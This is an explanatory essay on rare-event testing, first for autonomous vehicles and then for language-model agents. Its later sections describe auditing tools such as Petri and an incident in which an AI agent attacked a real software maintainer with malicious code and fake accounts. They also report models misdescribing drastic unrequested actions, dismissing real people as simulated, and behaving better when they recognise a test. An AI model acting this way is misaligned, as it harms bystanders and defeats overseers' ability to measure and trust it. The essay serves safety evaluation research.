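*A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) reports that researchers have used splitting to check the safety of air traffic control, where the rare event is a collision between aircraft. For cars, *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) proposed estimating the probability of a dangerous event in normal traffic instead of verifying that a car always drives correctly, partly because correct driving is hard to define. For example, a car may have to break a traffic rule to escape an out-of-control truck. The paper measured danger mainly by the shortest time to collision during a run.

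*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) uses the robustness of a temporal-logic formula as the score for splitting. The score that guides many searches for a single failure can therefore also help estimate how often failures occur.

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) covers a competition on models with random behaviour. In a lane-change problem with several automated vehicles, splitting estimated the collision probability at around 10⁻⁷, while plain sampling returned zero. Plain sampling would need about ten million episodes on average to see one collision, so its zero is consistent with the splitting estimate. The vehicles used a fixed rule about time to collision to decide whether to complete a lane change, so this isn't a test of a learned policy.

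Companies have adopted some of these methods. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review conducted with practitioners, covers a method that learns a distribution of traffic scenarios from real data and then applies subset simulation. The practitioners already used similar techniques but saw the large number of variables in a scenario as a key limitation.

### What a bad score does

A bad score can make the estimate unreliable even when it is right on average. Suppose the collision probability is still 0.0001, but the gap gives no warning because another vehicle hits the car from the side. In the extreme case, every run passes the first three levels, and one in 10,000 passes the last. The product of these fractions is still 0.0001, but with 1,000 runs at the last level, the estimate is zero about 90% of the time and at least 0.001 otherwise. This is the same plateau problem, and here an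 estimate of zero can be mistaken for evidence of safety.

*Importance sampling* has a similar weakness. It makes dangerous choices more common and gives each run a weight to compensate. For example, the test program might make the lead vehicle brake with a probability of 50% instead of 5%, and hold its speed with a probability of 45% instead of 90%.

| Collision | True probability | Probability in the test | Weight of each run |
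|---|---|---|---|
| Brake four times | 0.000006 | 0.0625 | 0.0001 |
| Brake twice, hold speed eight times | 0.00108 | 0.00042 | 2.56 |

The test produces the first collision much more often but the second less often, and the second accounts for almost all the risk. About 66% of the time, a set of 1,000 runs doesn't include the second collision, and the estimate is then about 170 times too low. If that collision occurs once, the estimate is more than twice the true risk. For this reason, *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) tries to approximate the whole distribution of failures, whereas a search for one failure can converge on a single type.

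In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), a surrogate learned which starting states of a simple car-following model led to a collision within ten seconds. Importance sampling quickly converged to 0.00845, the failure probability the paper had estimated from 100 million random samples. A bound based on counting failures in plain samples varied much more. For a quadrotor, however, the surrogate's predicted failure region missed some failures. A sampler that drew only from that region would leave them out of its estimate, however long it ran.

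### What can prove that a neural policy is safe

A program that merges states into cells and stores only the links between cells can report false failures. *Predicate abstraction* can too, but it never misses a real failure. A predicate is a condition on the state, such as "the gap is below 10 metres", and all states that satisfy the same predicates form one abstract state. The program links two abstract states if the network's action in at least one state of the first can lead to a state in the second. Every path in the policy graph then has a counterpart in the abstract graph, so the policy is safe if no abstract path reaches a collision.

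Suppose the only predicate is "the cars have collided". All states without a collision then form one abstract state, including those where the car is one metre behind the lead vehicle and closing fast. The abstract graph therefore contains a path to a collision even if the network always brakes long before the car gets that close. When the program finds that this path doesn't exist in reality, it adds a predicate that separates the states it had merged, perhaps "the gap is below 10 metres", and tries again.

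Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann applied the idea to the policy graph in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2022), but supplied the predicates by hand. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann automated that step in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2023) and proved that, for finite models, the process always ends with either a proof of safety or a real failing path. They tested 27 combinations of planning problem and network with a limit of 12 hours each, and the program proved 14 policies safe, found failures in six and left seven undecided. None of the general methods they tried in the model checker nuXmv proved any policy safe.

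The table lists the time each proof took in Blocksworld, where the policy must not leave too many blocks on the table. All the networks have two hidden layers, and the ones timed here ignore the cost of moves.

| Problem | 16 neurons per layer | 32 neurons | 64 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 9 s | 13 s | 82 s |
| 6 blocks | 255 s | 281 s | 5,934 s |
| 8 blocks | 29,156 s | undecided | undecided |

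A constraint solver has to analyse the network for each possible link. According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), the computation needed for such exact analysis grows exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case. Predicate abstraction considers only one decision at a time, whereas bounded model checking needs a separate copy of the network for every step of a path.

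Greedy best-first search also helps to prove safety here. It ranks abstract states by how many predicates differ from those of an unsafe state. Only the last round has to explore the whole reachable abstract graph. In earlier rounds, the program can stop at the first path to an unsafe state, which the heuristic finds sooner. With the heuristic, the program solved seven more of the 27 cases, and one of the six-block proofs took 281 seconds instead of 3,660.

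*Neural Action Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent and Hoffmann, 2024) made the method practical for policies that choose only among the actions allowed in each state. The 2026 version by Vinzent and colleagues calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability of failure and stops when they are within 0.05 of each other. It finished on 16 of 32 cases. For one four-block policy with 64 neurons per layer, it bounded the worst-case failure probability between 0.17 and 0.19 after about two hours. For all four policies in a transport problem, it could only bound the probability between 0.1 and 1. These bounds are far too coarse to verify a failure rate like 10⁻⁶.

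Another approach replaces the network with a policy that is easier to analyse. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (2024), trained sets of decision trees to imitate neural policies. The trees performed about as well as the networks on most problems, and proofs were often orders of magnitude faster. But a proof that the trees are safe doesn't show that the network is. In one robot task, the neural policy could drive into a wall, while its tree copies happened to turn away at the last step.

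Schubert and Höller, in *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* (2026), stored whole sets of states as compact diagrams. For one eight-block policy, this reduced the time from 12,140 to 1,459 seconds. The safety of another policy remained undecided, but their breadth-first search established that no path of up to 28 steps was unsafe. An unfinished search can therefore rule out failures within a certain number of steps if it has covered every path up to that length.

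These methods need the policy's internal structure and a formal model of its environment. For a driving policy that processes camera images in a realistic simulator, the internal structure may be available, but a formal model of the environment is not. The policy's network is also far larger than the ones in these proofs.

### From the simulator to the road

A proof about a model applies to the real world only if the model includes everything that can happen there. In the robot task, Jain and Cascioli's team used a model that allowed more sensor readings than the real environment could produce. Safety in the model therefore implied safety in that environment, but a failure found in the model might be impossible in reality.

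Simulators usually offer no such guarantee in either direction. PhysX produced a false failure with the can in the basket, and the learned simulator of the walking robot missed falls. Estimated failure rates also depend on the simulated traffic. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* criticizes studies that report failure rates without evidence that those rates reflect real-world outcomes. It also found that forcing surrounding vehicles into extreme manoeuvres, regardless of what the tested car could handle, led to highly erroneous results.

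One partial check is to repeat a failure in other simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) introduces MultiSim, which searches for lane-keeping failures that don't depend on a particular simulator. The same test can pass in one simulator and fail in another, so the paper also tests classifiers that predict these disagreements during the search. A failure in several simulators is more credible than a failure in one, but the simulators may share an error.

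None of this evidence shows how often simulated crashes recur on real roads. To measure that, a team could recreate a random sample of its simulated failures on a test track. If none of 20 recurred, the calculation behind the 3/*n* rule would give a 95% upper bound of about 14% on the share of simulated failures that recur. The result would apply only to failures like those the search found, and it would not show how many real failures the simulator missed.

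## Can language-model agents be searched in the same way?

A language-model agent works through a task by calling a language model repeatedly. At each turn, the model reads the *transcript*, which holds its instructions and everything written so far. It then writes either a message or a *tool call*, which is a request to, for example, run a command, open a file or send an email. The result goes into the transcript, and the next turn begins. The agent is therefore a policy that observes the transcript and acts by writing messages and tool calls.

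An agent's state consists of the transcript plus everything the tools can change, such as files and accounts. The transcript is far easier to restore than the state of a physics engine, because it is text and the model normally keeps nothing else between turns. A tester can also change one sentence in the middle and let the agent continue from there. The rest of the state may be harder to restore, because a program can copy a disk and put it back later but can't undo sending an email.

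Language models usually sample their words at random, so the same transcript can lead to different actions, and the search tree branches on the agent's actions as well as the environment's. If the agent takes a forbidden action in 2% of continuations from some state, the repetition formula for random simulators gives 114 continuations for a 90% chance of seeing that action at least once. Duplicate detection also removes almost nothing, because two transcripts hardly ever match word for word.

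### An auditor that can go back

In October 2025, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, released Petri, a tool in which one language model tests another. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes how an audit works:

1. A person writes a *seed*, a short description of the situation to test.
2. The *auditor* model invents the details, writes standing instructions for the *target* model, declares the available tools and sends the first message.
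3. The target replies or calls a tool. The auditor makes up the tool's result, and no real code runs.
4. This continues until the auditor ends the conversation or reaches a turn limit.
5. A *judge* model reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on a list of dimensions, with a written reason for each score.

Since the auditor invents the tool results, the environment is text too and can easily be restored. The auditor can return the target to an earlier point and try something else. Only the auditor remembers all of the abandoned branch; the target has no record of it. In one seed, the auditor plays a user at the start of a manic episode who wants help with a reckless plan. If the target urges caution, the auditor can go back and describe the plan differently to see whether the target still urges caution.

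This search backtracks when the target behaves well, whereas the Super Mario search backtracked when Mario lost a life. It has no open list and no score for each waiting state, so the auditor uses its own judgment to decide where to return and what to change. Resending the same message can also help, because the target's reply is random. Petri can store replies for reuse, but according to Meridian Labs, it has kept those of sibling branches separate since version 3.0.6, so a repeated message gets a fresh reply.

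The first release of Petri tested 14 models on 111 seeds and drew out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) raised the number of seeds to 181. Two auditors each ran every seed on each target, and three judges each scored every transcript, giving 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores per target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. Grok 4 stood out for taking drastic steps nobody had requested and then misdescribing them when questioned. Those models are now old, but Anthropic has included Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

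### The judge's score as a heuristic

Robustness measures how far a run is from violating a formula. The judge's score measures how bad the target's conduct looks to a language model with a written rubric. This lets a tester look for failures that nobody can write as a formula, such as misleading a user. But the score isn't a distance, so it doesn't measure how many steps separate a transcript scored 4 from one scored 10. Petri also computes the score only after the audit, so the auditor's impression steers the search. A program could in principle score unfinished branches and extend the one with the worst score, which would be much closer to best-first search.

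Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models. Their absolute level depends on how many seeds could plausibly provoke the behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary. The judge also rates the audit, including whether the auditor carried out a valid scenario, because bad conduct in a broken scenario is weak evidence about the model.

Evidence on how often judges are wrong is limited. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with human labels on 65 transcripts, but only for whether the target had voiced suspicion of a test. A judge that scored one dimension per call agreed with people better than one that scored all dimensions at once. The paper did not validate the score for concerning behaviour. Judges also refuse to score some transcripts, and some targets reveal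 only part of their reasoning.

Searching makes these errors matter more, because a search returns the branch with the highest score. If nine branches are equally harmless and the judge's random error has a standard deviation of one point, the top branch will score about 1.5 points too high on average.

Ahlqvist and colleagues also tested whether extra branches help. They raised the limit from 30 turns to 235 and let the auditor go back. The median number of branches was eight for Claude Sonnet 4.6, nine for Opus 4.8 and five for GPT-5.5. For all three, the branch with the highest score for concerning behaviour scored higher than an ordinary single-branch audit. Some of that gain probably comes from taking the best of several noisy scores. The selected branches were also three to five times as long as ordinary transcripts, which gives the target more chances to misbehave. The experiment can't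 show whether going back finds more than starting again, because it has no control that spends the same money on fresh audits, the counterpart of random episodes.

### Behaviours too rare to sample

Plain sampling is poor at estimating the probability of very rare behaviours, just as it is for very rare crashes. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) studied a narrow version of this problem, estimating the chance that a random prompt makes one particular *token* (a word or part of a word) the model's top choice.

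*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) covers broader kinds of behaviour and cites Uesato and colleagues' work on driving agents as a predecessor. It defines a prompt's *elicitation probability* as the chance that the model shows the behaviour in reply, and forecasts from the highest values in a sample of prompts. Very small probabilities are measurable in language models in a way they rarely are in simulators, because the model computes a probability for every possible next token. A tester who can read these values can multiply those of the tokens in a particular reply to get the reply's probability without waiting for it to occur.

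Suppose the highest probability that any single prompt elicits a behaviour is 10⁻⁶ among 100 prompts, 10⁻⁵ among 1,000 and 10⁻⁴ among 10,000. If the trend continues, the worst of a million prompts will elicit it with a probability of about 10⁻², and the behaviour will soon appear in use. The forecast assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and it would miss a trigger unlike anything in the sample. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) studies the case where the tester sees only the model's replies, and cites importance-sampling methods from reliability engineering.

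A forecast gives a probability but no example to study. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods that produce examples. If *p*(*y*) is the probability that the model produces transcript *y*, and *S* is the event that a transcript shows the behaviour, the aim is to sample from

*p*(*y* | *S*) = *p*(*y*)/*p*(*S*) if *y* shows the behaviour, and 0 otherwise.

The benchmark's task is to produce a range of failures in proportion to their probability, whereas adaptive stress testing looked for the single most probable one. A simple baseline samples the model until it has enough real examples of a behaviour, then trains a copy of the model on them. If the behaviour occurs once in 10,000 transcripts, collecting 100 examples takes about a million samples. Even so, no earlier training method beat this baseline. The benchmark defines each behaviour by a text pattern, which avoids judge errors, but an agent's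 conduct over a long task is harder to define that way.

### Replaying an incident with one thing changed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which the agent had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The agent was deliberately given access to the real internet, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the agent took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world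 harm resulted.

Nobody could restore the full state, since it included the live internet. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restored a shortened transcript instead. When a long task outgrows the amount of text a model can read, the agent's software replaces the transcript with a summary. The team took the summary from just before the agent submitted the code and replaced wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. A version of Petri without internet access simulated the environment from the original record. The team tested nine different numbers of added statements, with 25 runs of up to 50 turns for each, so each model had 225 runs. Separately, the team asked the models directly about the situation.

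With about four statements, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Even with all 16 statements, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, where preparing an attack counted as continuing it. After the team added an explicit instruction not to attack in another section, the agent continued in three of 25 runs.

This last comparison changes only the explicit instruction, so it supports the conclusion that the instruction greatly reduced the attack rate, though it didn't reliably stop the attack. With 25 runs, the remaining attack rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 31%. The effects of the 16 individual statements are harder to interpret, because the team chose statements at random for the intermediate levels and averaged the results.

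Other models were resumed from the same summaries, and Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. The starting state is therefore a bug in the sense used for planning policies, since another policy does better from there. This is much easier to prove for an agent than for a car about to crash, because an agent can almost always stop. It is harder to decide whether the agent's conduct was wrong. The gap between the models' answers and their conduct also depended on the question. When the team asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether a real person would be harmed, the gap remained clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

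### Agents that recognise the test

Language models often recognize that they are being tested, and some write this in their reasoning. A protocol model behaves the same whether or not anyone is checking it. A driving policy may act differently in a simulator because the images look different, but it doesn't recognize that it is being tested.

An agent's suspicion that it is being tested can bias the results in either direction. If it thinks the test is of its conduct, it may behave better than usual. Suppose it recognises 80% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the others. The measured misbehaviour rate is 1%, while the rate in real use, where there is no test to recognise, is 5%. If the agent instead believes its victims are simulated, it may do things it would not do to real people, and the test then overstates the danger.

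Järviniemi and colleagues ran into both problems in a larger experiment with 100 invented cybersecurity scenarios. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the share in which its reasoning correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. The rates in the first column apply only to these scenarios, not to ordinary use.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
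|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret, although its attacks broke the task's rules even in a simulation. The low figures for newer Claude models are uncertain for the opposite reason, because suspecting a test may have improved their behavior. They suspected a test of their conduct much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs, and the team could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment. A model's reasoning also shows only part of what it can detect. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 identified it as at least partly an alignment test 45% of the time.

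It would be a mistake to discard every bad run in which the agent calls its surroundings simulated. During the real incident, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character. In the replay, it repeatedly supported this claim by pointing to the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers have such files. Anthropic found a similar tendency in its own incidents, where Claude disregarded evidence that it was on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such runs as important evidence of misalignment.

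Testers can also try to remove the clues. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) separates clues in the simulated environment, such as inconsistent tool results, from clues in the task itself. An auditor can fix the first kind, but the test may depend on an unusual temptation in the task. Petri 2.0 added more realistic seeds and a classifier that sends implausible auditor moves back for rewriting. Together, these changes cut voiced suspicion by a median of 47.3% on Claude models, but they also made some opportunities for misconduct so inconspicuous that targets missed them.

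Ahlqvist and colleagues went further, using a small greedy search to make audits more realistic. At each turn, the auditor writes four candidate moves and revises each twice, using criticism from a copy of the target. The copy then compares the candidates in pairs, and the audit continues with the one that looks most like real use. To measure realism, they showed the copy an audit and a real transcript and asked which was more realistic. If the copy couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the audit half the time.

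| Target | Ordinary audit chosen | Refined audit chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Scores for concerning behaviour rose for three of the targets but fell for GPT-5.5. Many of its high scores had come from drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator when it couldn't reach anyone responsible, and the realistic audits rarely created that situation. In another experiment, Anthropic gave the auditor real system instructions, tool definitions and code. The share of audits that passed as real rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the targets cheated on their tasks about as often as before. Real tools don't remove every clue that an agent is being tested. In April 2026, UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* described an agent that identified the institute by name from inside an isolated environment.

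In the comparison of branches, the most concerning ones were much less realistic than the refined audits. A best-first search that followed only the judge's score would probably also drift towards conversations that no real user would have. It would need a penalty for implausible moves, like the log *p* that adaptive stress testing adds at each step. The penalty could be based on the target model's own assessment of realism, but the model under test would then influence which tests it is given. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of a target exploiting this, though they did not test for it.
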